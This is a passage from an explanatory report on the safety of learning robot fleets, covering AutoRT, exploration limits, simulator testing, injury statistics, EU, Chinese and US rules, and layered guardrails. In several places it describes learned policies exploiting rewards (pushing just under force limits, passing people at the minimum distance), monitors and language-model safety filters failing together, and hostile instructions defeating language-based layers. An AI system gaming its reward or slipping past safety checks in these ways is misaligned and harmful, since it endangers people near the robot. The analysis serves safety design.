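A robot that learns between releases runs a fixed policy while software records its attempts. Engineers later train a new version, test it and install it. Ahn and colleagues similarly kept data collection separate from the control policy. They retrained RT-1 on equal parts of its original data and data collected with AutoRT. They acknowledge that the best results would probably require the policy and the data collection to develop together.

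A robot that learns during operation keeps updating its policy, so the version an assessor tests in the morning may be replaced by the afternoon. If a fleet ran 360 episodes a day, AutoRT's average, and updated its policy every 100 episodes, it would go through more than three versions a day. Nobody could repeat a meaningful assessment that often. The assessor would have to rely on limits outside the policy and on a rule for how much each update may change the policy.

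A robot's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. The practice rule that Fang and colleagues used favours the tasks a robot does badly, so it changes how often the robot attempts each task even if its policy stays the same. A robot that stores memories of earlier episodes can also act differently as those memories accumulate. An approval should therefore list everything that can change by itself, including task frequencies and stored memories.

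### When the score rewards disorder

Whatever the learning process rewards can push a fleet towards its limits. In AutoRT's novelty pilot, the pressure came from human supervisors, who rearranged the rooms to raise the spoken scores.

The supervisors were also responsible for noticing hazards, yet they left overturned bins that someone in a shared office could trip over. Ahn and colleagues present the pilot as showing a benefit of measuring diversity, because immediate feedback let people vary the data faster. That is a fair claim about the data, but the diversity score did not account for safety.

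The score also didn't use the images between the start and end of an episode. A robot that knocked someone's elbow on the way to a cup would get the same score as one that didn't, if the final scene looked the same. An operator could keep the score but limit what it can influence, for example by letting supervisors swap the toys on a table but not move furniture.

A learned policy can exploit a reward more persistently than a supervisor can. A policy penalised only for force pauses can learn to push slightly below the threshold, and one rewarded for speed can learn to pass people at the smallest permitted distance. Passing people this closely breaks no limit, but it uses up the margin the engineer left for sensor errors. If the limit is 0.5 metres and the robot's typical closest approach falls from 0.9 metres to 0.51, the risk rises even though the number of violations stays at zero.

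### How engineers restrain exploration

A robot can find a better way to do a task only by trying movements it doesn't usually make, which researchers call exploration. Wang and colleagues and *Learning from Fleet Experience* describe fleets with high success rates, but those rates do not show how the robots behaved near people while they were learning.

Even modest exploration can break a limit often. Suppose a policy normally moves an arm at 0.4 metres per second, the cap is 0.6, and exploration adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single command then exceeds the cap about 2.3% of the time. If an episode has 100 commands and each varies independently, the chance that at least one exceeds the cap is

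1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A motion filter between the policy and the motors can cap speed commands at 0.6, so that the robot explores only at permitted speeds. The learning software then has to store the arm's actual speed. If it stores the original command of 0.7 and the attempt succeeds, training will favour 0.7, although the arm never moved that fast. Over many updates, the policy's commands could drift further above the cap. Nobody would notice until the filter failed, and then the robot would move faster than it would have before training.

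Engineers can also choose practice tasks that are easy to undo, like the paired tasks that Fang and colleagues used. At AutoRT's pace, their robot would still need help about 24 times a day. A task that is easy to undo can also hurt someone. For example, a drawer can trap fingers each time it closes.

A robot that learns from penalties for unsafe events, as in SafeVLA, still has to experience or predict some of those events. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a collision does no harm, which is one of the better reasons to practise there first. On a real robot, the outer limits have to be safe for the worst movement that exploration can produce, because the robot will eventually try it.

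### Testing a policy in generated video

Engineers can't safely run thousands of tests of a policy beside a real hand or an open blade. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested policies in generated video instead. The team further trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings. Given a camera image and a series of planned robot positions, the model generates the images the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy uses those images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats without any robot moving.

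The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real attempts, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions well but underestimated their success rates.

To measure ranking errors, the team looked for pairs that the simulator had put in the wrong order. For each item, they took the largest real difference in success rate among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averaged over all n items:

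ranking error = (1/n) × the sum of these largest differences

Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 60% and 80% of the time in the real world, and the simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order. Each of those two has a real success rate 0.10 away from the policy it was misranked against, and the third is ranked correctly, so it counts as 0. The ranking error is the average of the three values, about 0.07, where 0 is a perfect ranking.

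The team also used the simulator to predict which changes to a scene would harm the strongest policy most. They edited images to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built matching scenes with real objects. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Unfamiliar objects harmed the policy's performance most, and extra toys harmed it least.

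In many failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy steered the robot towards something more familiar. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a banana. A task filter that approved the brush task would not have checked what else the robot might pick up.

The simulator also exposed unsafe behaviour. The team generated scenes with hazards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded those where the picture or the instruction alone revealed the danger. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, a real robot did the same things.

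These examples are useful because both instructions sound harmless. A task filter could reasonably pass them, and the danger would appear only when the policy moved the arm. Choromanski and colleagues give examples of such behaviour but don't report how often it occurs, so their study can't be used to estimate an injury rate.

The simulator also underestimates how often a robot succeeds, which can hide dangers. A policy that fails to pick up a knife in the simulator can't cut anyone there, but it might succeed in a real kitchen. The simulator models contact with small objects unreliably, and in one generated video an object appeared from nowhere. Each test lasted eight seconds, much too short for a pan of oil to overheat, and people had to score the videos by hand.

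The simulator ranks versions well enough to show when a new one is probably worse than the old one at a task. Deciding whether either version is safe enough requires real rates of harm, which the simulator doesn't provide.

### What a clean record can prove

The earlier bound on AutoRT's injury rate assumes a clean record, but Ahn and colleagues report no injury count, so that record is hypothetical. If the true rate is p injuries per episode and episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

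(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 77,000 episodes, this gives the earlier bound of about one injury in 26,000. A robot fleet working at AutoRT's pace could therefore injure someone about every ten weeks on average and still have a 5% chance of finishing the project without an injury. One injury in those 77,000 episodes would raise the bound to about one in 16,000.

The calculation assumes a constant injury rate, which is doubtful if the robots keep learning. After a change that could affect safety, a cautious assessor would count only the episodes run with the current version.

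| How long one version runs | Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hypothetical record | 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| One week | 2,520 | 1 in 840 |
| One day | 360 | 1 in 120 |
| 100 episodes | 100 | 1 in 33 |

A fleet that improves every week never builds up much direct evidence that any one version is safe. To show a rate below one injury in a million episodes, a single version would need to complete 3 million episodes without an injury, which would take almost 23 years at AutoRT's pace. Discarding all evidence from earlier versions is often too strict, because most updates change little. But anyone who combines the records of several versions has to explain why the latest is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, and the records alone can't establish that.

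Deliberately difficult tests provide evidence faster, because they don't have to wait for a hazard to turn up. They can still mislead. If a policy behaves dangerously in 2% of difficult scenes, it has a 13% chance of passing 100 such scenes without a mistake. Now suppose engineers train eight versions, all equally dangerous, and release whichever does best. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

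1 − (1 − 0.13)⁸ ≈ 67%

The perfect score would then mostly reflect luck. Engineers can avoid this by retesting the chosen version on scenes they did not use to choose it.

### Releasing a new version

A sound release begins with freezing the version, which means saving everything that determines how the robot behaves, including the weights, prompts, written rules, filter settings and maps. If engineers save only the weights, they may be unable to reproduce an accident caused by a change in the prompt.

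Regression tests then check whether the new version still handles situations that earlier versions handled safely. The test set should include every past incident and near miss. A release test needs far more attempts than the few dozen that Ahn and colleagues used to check their retrained RT-1. It must also record how close the robot's arm came to people and which objects it touched by mistake.

Next, the operator can install the new version on a few robots. Suppose it behaves dangerously once in every 100 episodes. In a fleet of 20 robots that runs 360 episodes a day, installing it on every robot would lead to about 3.6 dangerous events a day, compared with about one every five or six days if it were installed on a single robot. However, the problem may take weeks to show up on that one robot.

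Staged expansion works best when the operator changes one thing at a time. A new version should run in familiar rooms with familiar tasks before it runs in a new kitchen. If the version and the kitchen change together and near misses double, the operator can't tell which change was responsible. The first stage can use a closed room where a failure would only break dishes. A few hundred episodes there will reveal frequent problems, but they can't justify moving straight to a busy cafeteria.

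Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a less safe version sooner. Suppose the old version had 20 near misses in 10,000 episodes and the new one had 40 in the same number. A gap this large could arise by chance, but it would be unusual if the two versions were equally safe. Injuries would probably be too rare to show any difference. The log should also record how close each robot came to a limit, because a count alone would miss a policy that had learned to stay just inside it.

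If the new version turns out to be worse, the operator can roll back to the old one. Engineers need to restore the complete frozen version, since nobody has tested the old weights with the new prompt. They should also mark the data that the faulty version collected. Otherwise the next version may train on it and learn the same fault.

### The EU's machinery rules

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace an older directive on machine safety. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), the delays to the EU's AI rules do not postpone this date. The article also reports that ISO had not yet published any of the five texts on humanoid and legged robots covered in a trade-press guide, so manufacturers will have to comply with the law before those standards are available.

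The Regulation treats a group that builds robots for its own use as a manufacturer. It exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A robot in a laboratory's mock kitchen could meet those conditions, and the Regulation would then not limit how it collects data. A fleet like AutoRT's, which worked for seven months in offices and cafeterias that people were using, would probably not qualify.

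The European Union defines a safety function more broadly than ISO does. Failure of the function only has to increase risk, whereas ISO requires the increase to be immediate. The Regulation also explicitly includes software among safety components. AutoRT's task filter, which was hard to classify under ISO's definitions, would therefore fit more easily into the EU's.

This classification affects who has to check the filter. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. A learned filter that protects people might fall into one of these two categories, but a learned policy that only moves the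 arm would not.

It is unclear whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving, because the Regulation's definitions do not include the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would have to meet the stricter requirements, and Intertek would benefit because it sells assessments. The opposite reading seems at least as natural, since a frozen model doesn't evolve by itself. A manufacturer that adopts this narrower reading should still expect questions from a regulator if it replaces the frozen model every week.

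According to CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery makers, the Regulation also requires the risk assessment for a self-evolving machine to cover its behaviour after it enters service, particularly where it will move and which tasks it will perform. For a fleet with an open list of tasks, that again requires a boundary that holds whatever the task proposer suggests. Software that performs a safety function must also store data each time it makes a decision.

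### When an update makes the operator a manufacturer

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The European Union's definition covers purely digital changes, so new weights could qualify, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them and they create a new hazard or increase a risk. They must also require either protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

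The table applies the definition to a few invented cases. A regulator or court might judge them differently.

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the policy every month, as its documents describe | Not substantial | The manufacturer planned it |
| An operator trains the robot to carry knives, which requires a new person sensor wired into the safety controller | Substantial | An unplanned hazard requires a new protective device |
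| An operator does the same but adds only a written rule about knives | Probably substantial | The hazard still requires the sensor, even if nobody installs it |
| An operator's update makes the robot better at finding cups | Not substantial | It adds no risk |

If a manufacturer used the first case as a loophole by describing every possible update as planned, it would have to cover those updates in its original risk assessment, which is hard to do for skills the robot hasn't learned yet. The more serious gap concerns changes that increase risk without requiring a new guard or extra stability. For example, the robot might start carrying full mugs near power strips. The sensible remedy might be a better task filter, which may or may not count as a protective device under the definition.

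### What the amended AI Act leaves to 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add requirements for AI safety components in machinery. Industry objected to complying with two sets of rules. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that this dispute nearly derailed negotiations to amend the Act, and that the European Parliament wanted to exempt toys and medical devices as well as machinery.

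The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers will lack AI-specific protection in the meantime. It argues that technical standards can help manufacturers but can't replace legal duties. The Confederation gives little weight to the Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving safety components, but it is right that the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data have no direct equivalent yet. If a fleet trains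 its own person detector, the detector could therefore face an outside assessment in 2027 without detailed legal rules about its training data.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act. Its recitals tie the term to the provider's intended purpose and exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance. A filter like AutoRT's would probably still qualify because it rejects dangerous tasks as well as impossible ones. A general reasoning model whose provider forbids safety-critical use probably would not qualify, even if an operator relied on it to stop a robot.

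### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety covers both conventional safety functions placed around AI and the use of AI inside a safety function. It sorts AI technology by how well engineers can justify its safety, from simple models that existing safety standards can cover to systems for which no known methods are sufficient. A large vision-language-action model is much closer to the latter.

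The report contains guidance rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. It supports what appears to be the most practical arrangement for a learning fleet, a frequently updated policy inside a conventional safety function that rarely changes. It does not specify which practice tasks are acceptable or how much evidence a weekly release needs. Sárosi found a similar lag in humanoid robotics, where key safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology and fewer studies address standards than physical safety.

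### China and the United States

A draft guideline from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover capability tests, safety governance, unique identifiers for robots, and assessments of social impact. The public could comment on the draft until 23 September 2026. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* describes an earlier national framework that covers embodied AI as well as humanoids and includes safety and ethics standards for the whole life cycle.

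Unique identifiers would help match an accident to a particular robot, but investigators would still need to know which software version it was running. The draft is a plan for writing standards, so it does not yet restrict how a company collects training data. It also defines humanoids partly by their human-like form, which would exclude a one-armed robot on wheels. Deployment is moving faster than this schedule. In June 2026, the ministry and China's state assets regulator began an initiative that aims to have robots in regular use in representative settings by the end of the year, with capacity to deploy on the order of 10,000.

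The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards, together with employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, has urged policymakers to prefer industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation. Agility would have to comply with any binding rules, so it has an interest in the outcome.

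An American employer doesn't need a federal safety agency's approval before its robots start practising tasks in an office, or before it installs a new policy. The employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace protects employees, but it was not written to protect visitors. It also depends on someone recognising the hazard, which is difficult when the robot has only just learned the behaviour.

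## Whether imperfect guardrails add up

An employer that doesn't need approval to run a fleet of robots still has to judge whether its combined safeguards are enough, because no single one is. The force pause does nothing about spills, the task filter accepts some dangerous tasks, and a supervisor reacts too slowly to prevent a sudden blow. Engineers can either rely mainly on one simple layer that protects people whatever the learned model does, or combine several imperfect layers and expect few hazards to get past all of them.

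### The case for keeping safety outside the model

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) wants engineers to "decouple safety from the AI model's decisions" and proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical brake that still works when the AI fails.

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and vision-language-action models. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that every command from such a model should pass through a separate layer that the model can't bypass. Safety would then come from enforcing that boundary "rather than from assuming any single model is correct".

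The argument rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can put an upper bound on how often a learned model fails in open settings.
2. Protecting people from serious injury requires such a bound.
3. A simpler, separate layer can have one.
4. That layer covers the serious hazards.

If all four premises are true, people are protected however badly the model behaves. Neither Barez nor Kim and colleagues set out the premises in this form, and Kim and colleagues would reject the last one for a purely physical layer.

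### Can anyone bound a learned model's failures?

Driverless taxis are the best counterexample. Waymo, whose driving software relies heavily on machine learning, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, enough to estimate it fairly precisely. Only about three crashes caused serious injury or death, so the rate of those is less certain, but its 95% upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21.

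Waymo published the comparison itself, although it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires. The more important limitation is that the evidence came after release. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that proving a car's reliability by test driving could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo reached such distances by carrying passengers, so the public shared the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

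A taxi also repeats one kind of task, whereas AutoRT's 77,000 episodes covered 6,650 instructions, or fewer than 12 attempts at each on average. The exact form of the rule of thumb used earlier, given in *Physical AI*, puts the upper bound after n attempts without a failure at

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 attempts, this bound is 22%. An assessor could get a tighter bound by pooling the results for all the instructions, but only if future tasks resemble past ones. *Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, in which case 12 attempts provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

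Statistical methods can bound a learned system's errors under stated conditions. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a method for keeping a vision-language-action model's violation rate below 5%. The method met that target under four modest changes in conditions, but the median violation rate rose to 8.7% when one parameter moved outside the range used for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that missed about 5% of failures, as intended, when its data included every type of failure, and more when a type was absent.

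The premise is too strong as a general claim about learned models. But it seems right for an open-ended fleet that has not yet attempted the tasks it will face, because a fleet that seeks out new situations will keep producing new types of failure.

### Does protecting people require a bound?

People accept risks from one another without proof of how large those risks could be. An office manager lets a new cleaner use the kettle without calculating how often she is likely to hurt someone. If a robot would hurt fewer people than the cleaner would, replacing her with it could make the office safer, even if nobody can prove an upper limit on the robot's risk.

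Demanding a proven bound could also rule out a lot of useful software. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that the dependability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve.

The comparison with a cleaner is weaker for a fleet, though, because twenty robots with the same policy can misjudge a kettle in twenty kitchens on the same day. People near a robot gathering training data also get little in return for the risk.

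These replies justify caution, but they don't show that an operator must know how often the model fails. The operator can limit the harm of each failure instead. A robot with a sponge bolted to its arm can't stab anyone, however often its policy fails. The premise is easier to defend if it requires a limit on either how often failures happen or how much harm each one does.

### What a simple layer's bound leaves out

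Engineers can calculate how often the components of a conventional person sensor will fail dangerously, but the calculation doesn't cover people the sensor was never able to detect.

Suppose a sensor on a robot that works eight hours a day just meets performance level d. Its components fail dangerously about once in 125,000 working days. Suppose also that 20 people a day enter the room and that one in 1,000 crouches behind a counter, where the sensor can't detect them. The sensor misses someone every 50 days on average, even when all its components are working.

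Testing may not reveal the gap. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a nuclear power plant's safety-protection system and found that treating tests as independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because software can pass many tests and still fail too often. Similarly, a thousand successful tests with adults walking upright are little evidence that a robot will be safe around a visitor who crouches.

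A simple layer still has an advantage, because its gaps are easier to find. An assessor can walk round the kitchen with a floor plan and mark every place the sensor doesn't reach, but she has no comparable way to list what a vision-language model will miss.

### Harm without a collision

The most serious objection is that force and distance limits don't cover some dangerous actions. A robot could lay a tea towel on a lit stove, or put a bowl of nuts beside a visitor with a severe nut allergy. Someone could die in either case, even if the robot moved slowly, stayed inside its permitted area and touched nobody, as its physical guardrails required.

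Barez's own example supports this objection. A robot pours boiling water with the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A forbidden zone that keeps the arm 30 cm from the hand would protect the hand less than it seems, because the liquid in the earlier coffee example landed 43 cm from the cup. An engineer could enlarge the zone, but would first have to know that the robot might carry hot water.

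Kim and colleagues accept that physical filters can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, so they add a second gate that checks plans before the robot carries them out. This gate may itself use a foundation model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, goes further and argues that safety is not "an isolated module" and that future models will need internal representations of safety.

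A model that understands food and fire could avoid some harms that no force sensor can detect. Kim and colleagues reply that training a model to be safe doesn't stop its remaining mistakes from reaching the motors. Even an excellent model can't infer an allergy from a camera image, so somebody has to tell the robot about it.

A forbidden zone around the stove would address the tea towel hazard. But food moves around the office, so the operator would have to keep the robots out of every room where people eat. The argument for a separate layer is therefore strong for injuries caused by the robot's own body, but weaker for injuries caused by what the robot moves, pours or leaves behind.

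### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind divides its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In AutoRT, the written rules were a semantic safeguard, the force pause was a physical one and the supervisor was an operational one. When it announced AutoRT, Google DeepMind said that good prompts and self-critique could not guarantee safety by themselves, so it added conventional robot controls.

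In practice, the two approaches can lead to similar equipment. Google DeepMind uses physical stops, and Kim and colleagues want a check on plans as well as on movements. The approaches differ on whether at least one layer must be dependable by itself. In the Swiss cheese model, no layer has to be, so safety depends on the layers having holes in different places.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent and overlapping layers of safeguards for general-purpose AI, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. It adds that such layers are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

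### When failure rates multiply

Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit of combining safety techniques depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

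Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if each layer could stop the hazard by itself and the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Robot guardrails often don't meet the first condition. For example, if a robot has a force pause, a permitted area and a task filter, only the filter could stop it from putting a tea towel on a stove inside the permitted area.

Layers that guard against the same hazard can still share a fault. Suppose a robot has two person sensors, and each fails to detect someone once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors miss the same person once in a million times. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that affects both, such as a loss of power to the pair, both fail about

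0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

of the time, or once in 20,000. Reliability engineers call this 5% the beta factor. Replacing one of the sensors with a slightly better model would hardly change the result, whereas giving each its own power supply could change it a lot.

Software written by separate teams can share faults too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem.

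Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers often train them on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated link. An operator who buys the two best models may therefore get less protection than their separate scores suggest.

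Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on software agents. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions still missed 5.2% when used together, compared with the 1.1% predicted if their misses were independent. Fixed rules combined with one model came close to the rate predicted for that combination.

### A knife missing from the scene description

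AutoRT's task proposer and task filter both depended on the written scene description. According to the prompt that Ahn and colleagues printed, the filter received only the proposed tasks, so any information it had about the room came indirectly from that description.

Suppose a knife lies behind a mug and the description omits it. The proposer suggests wiping the counter. The filter has a rule against sharp objects, but it receives only the words "wipe the counter" and accepts the task. A second filter that reads the same words would probably accept it too, even if a different company trained it.

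A simple model shows how much a shared fault can matter. Let p be the share of unsuitable tasks that every filter misses, for example because the description omits the hazard. Let q be the chance that one filter misses any other unsuitable task, and n the number of filters. The share of unsuitable tasks that get past all of them is

m = p + (1 − p)qⁿ

AutoRT's filter missed 45% of unsuitable tasks in one sample. Ahn and colleagues don't report how many of those misses had a shared cause, so p = 0.30 is an assumption. With q = 0.214, the model reproduces the 45%:

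0.30 + 0.70 × 0.214 ≈ 0.45

| Filters | Missed, with a shared fault | Missed, if filters were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 31% | 9% |
| 5 | 30% | 2% |

Because of the shared fault, even a hundred filters would miss 30%, so improving the descriptions is more promising than adding filters. If better descriptions halved p to 0.15, a single filter would miss 33%, the same as two filters with the old descriptions. The operator could also give a second filter the camera image, so that it might detect a knife that the description left out. Neither change would help if the knife didn't appear in the camera image.

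Kim and colleagues want a safety layer to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and to share as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when both are foundation models. Giving the two different inputs is easier than giving them different training data, so an operator should probably start with the inputs.

Safety layers can also become less effective as the robot improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studied vision-language models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. As the policy learned, the remaining failures could be harder for an unchanged judge to detect. The study covered failed tasks rather than danger, but its result is a reason to retest the safety filter after each policy update. Hostile instructions can also defeat several language-based layers at once.

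### Layers that stop too much

Adding layers also adds false alarms. AutoRT's filter wrongly rejected 28 of 228 suitable tasks, or 12%. Two such filters with unrelated errors would together reject 23% of suitable tasks. An operator who loses nearly a quarter of the suitable tasks has a reason to loosen the filters.

An unnecessary stop can be dangerous too. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters the kitchen. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan still in its gripper. They would instead have the robot take a longer route to a safe place for the pan, staying at least 1.0 metre from the child. The minimum distance is 0.3 metres when the only danger is a collision.

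This is better than freezing, but 1.0 metre may be too little. In the earlier separation example, a child running at 3 metres per second required a separation of 1.45 metres. The plan also depends on a model recognising that the pan is hot. If the model misses this, the robot uses the 0.3-metre distance.

### An office kitchen with a supervisor

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is wiping the counter in an office kitchen. The kettle has just boiled, someone has left a knife by the sink, the floor is wet, and a visitor comes in for a glass of water. The robot's gripper can lift only 500 grams, and its arm pauses at 50 newtons of force. The robot also has a safety-rated person sensor and a task filter, and a supervisor stands nearby.

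| Hazard | Guardrail that acts | What it assumes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | The weak gripper can't lift it | Lifting is the only way to spill the water | The arm pushes it over |
| Knife | Staff remove it, or the filter rejects tasks that involve it | Somebody notices it, or the description includes it | The sponge sweeps it off the counter |
| Wet floor | The person sensor stops the robot early | The engineer allowed for poor grip | The robot slides into someone |
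| Visitor | The person sensor stops the arm | The sensor can detect her wherever she stands or reaches | She walks into the stopped arm |

The force pause does little to protect the visitor from the kettle. Suppose the full kettle weighs 2.5 kg and has a base 16 cm wide, so that it tips about an edge 8 cm from its centre. If the arm pushes it 20 cm above the counter and it doesn't slide, it tips at

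2.5 × 9.81 × 8 ÷ 20 ≈ 10 N

The arm pauses only at 50 newtons, five times this force. An engineer could lower the threshold, but then the robot might be unable to scrub off dried coffee. A raised rail around the kettle would be cheaper and would work without a model recognising the kettle.

Staff and the task filter can each prevent the knife accident, and they fail for mostly different reasons, so together they protect nearly as well as two fully independent checks would. If both fail, the supervisor may still notice the knife. But if staff come to rely on the filter and stop checking the counter, the layers are no longer independent.

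The wet floor changes how far away the robot must start to brake. Suppose it drives at 0.6 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and can slow down by 3.3 metres per second squared on a dry floor. With the visitor approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the separation formula gives 0.56 metres before allowances for sensor error. If wet tiles reduce the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the distance becomes

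1.6 × (0.1 + 1.2) + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.36 = 2.50 m

A sensor set up for a dry floor would therefore detect the visitor on time but stop the robot too late. The engineer should use the longer distance whenever the robot works near a sink. In a small kitchen, the robot will then rarely move while anyone else is there.

The visitor is safest once the robot has stopped, because it is holding only a sponge and stays upright without power. But if she has a nut allergy and the sponge has just wiped up peanut butter, none of the guardrails in the table will protect her. A colleague who knows about the allergy might protect her, and so might a rule that robots never wipe surfaces where people prepare food.

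The supervisor can move the kettle, mop the floor and warn the visitor, but she would be too slow to stop the arm from tipping the kettle.

### The same kitchen with a legged robot and no supervisor

Suppose the operator replaces the wheeled robot with a two-legged one that weighs 60 kg and can lift 5 kg, and nobody is watching. The kettle, knife, wet floor and visitor are the same.

| Protection | What happens to it |
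|---|---|
| Supervisor | Gone, so nobody mops the floor or moves the kettle |
| Weak gripper | Gone, so only written rules and a model's judgement keep the robot from lifting the kettle |
| Safe stop | Unreliable, because the robot can fall |
| Separation distance | Still works, but may be longer than the kitchen |
| Speed cap | Still works for blunt contact if the engineer recalculates it |
| Clearing and locked doors | Still work if staff keep to them |

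The operator removed the supervisor deliberately and can plan for her absence. The stronger gripper also removed a safeguard, but that is easier to overlook. The wheeled robot could not lift the kettle even if its camera, scene description and filter all failed. The legged robot can lift it, so preventing a scald now depends on layers that may all rely on the same scene description.

The stop is the next protection to fail. If the robot needs three seconds to put down the kettle and then two seconds to kneel, as in the earlier example, the visitor can walk

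1.6 × (3 + 2) = 8 m

before it is safe to approach. Few office kitchens are that long. If the robot's foot slips on the wet tiles, it may reach the floor in little more than a second, and anyone within reach could be hit by both the robot and the boiling water.

A stronger arm does less to weaken the speed cap. If the arm has an effective mass of 30 kg instead of 10, the earlier formula lowers the permitted speed towards someone's chest from 0.63 to 0.43 metres per second. The robot works more slowly, but the calculation remains valid for an ordinary bump, though it doesn't cover a knife in the gripper or a falling robot.

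An operator who still wants to use the legged robot here could run it at night behind a locked door, after staff have emptied the kettle and put away the knives. The lock should release only after the robot has knelt and switched off its motors. If opening the door cut the power, the robot could fall just as someone walked in.
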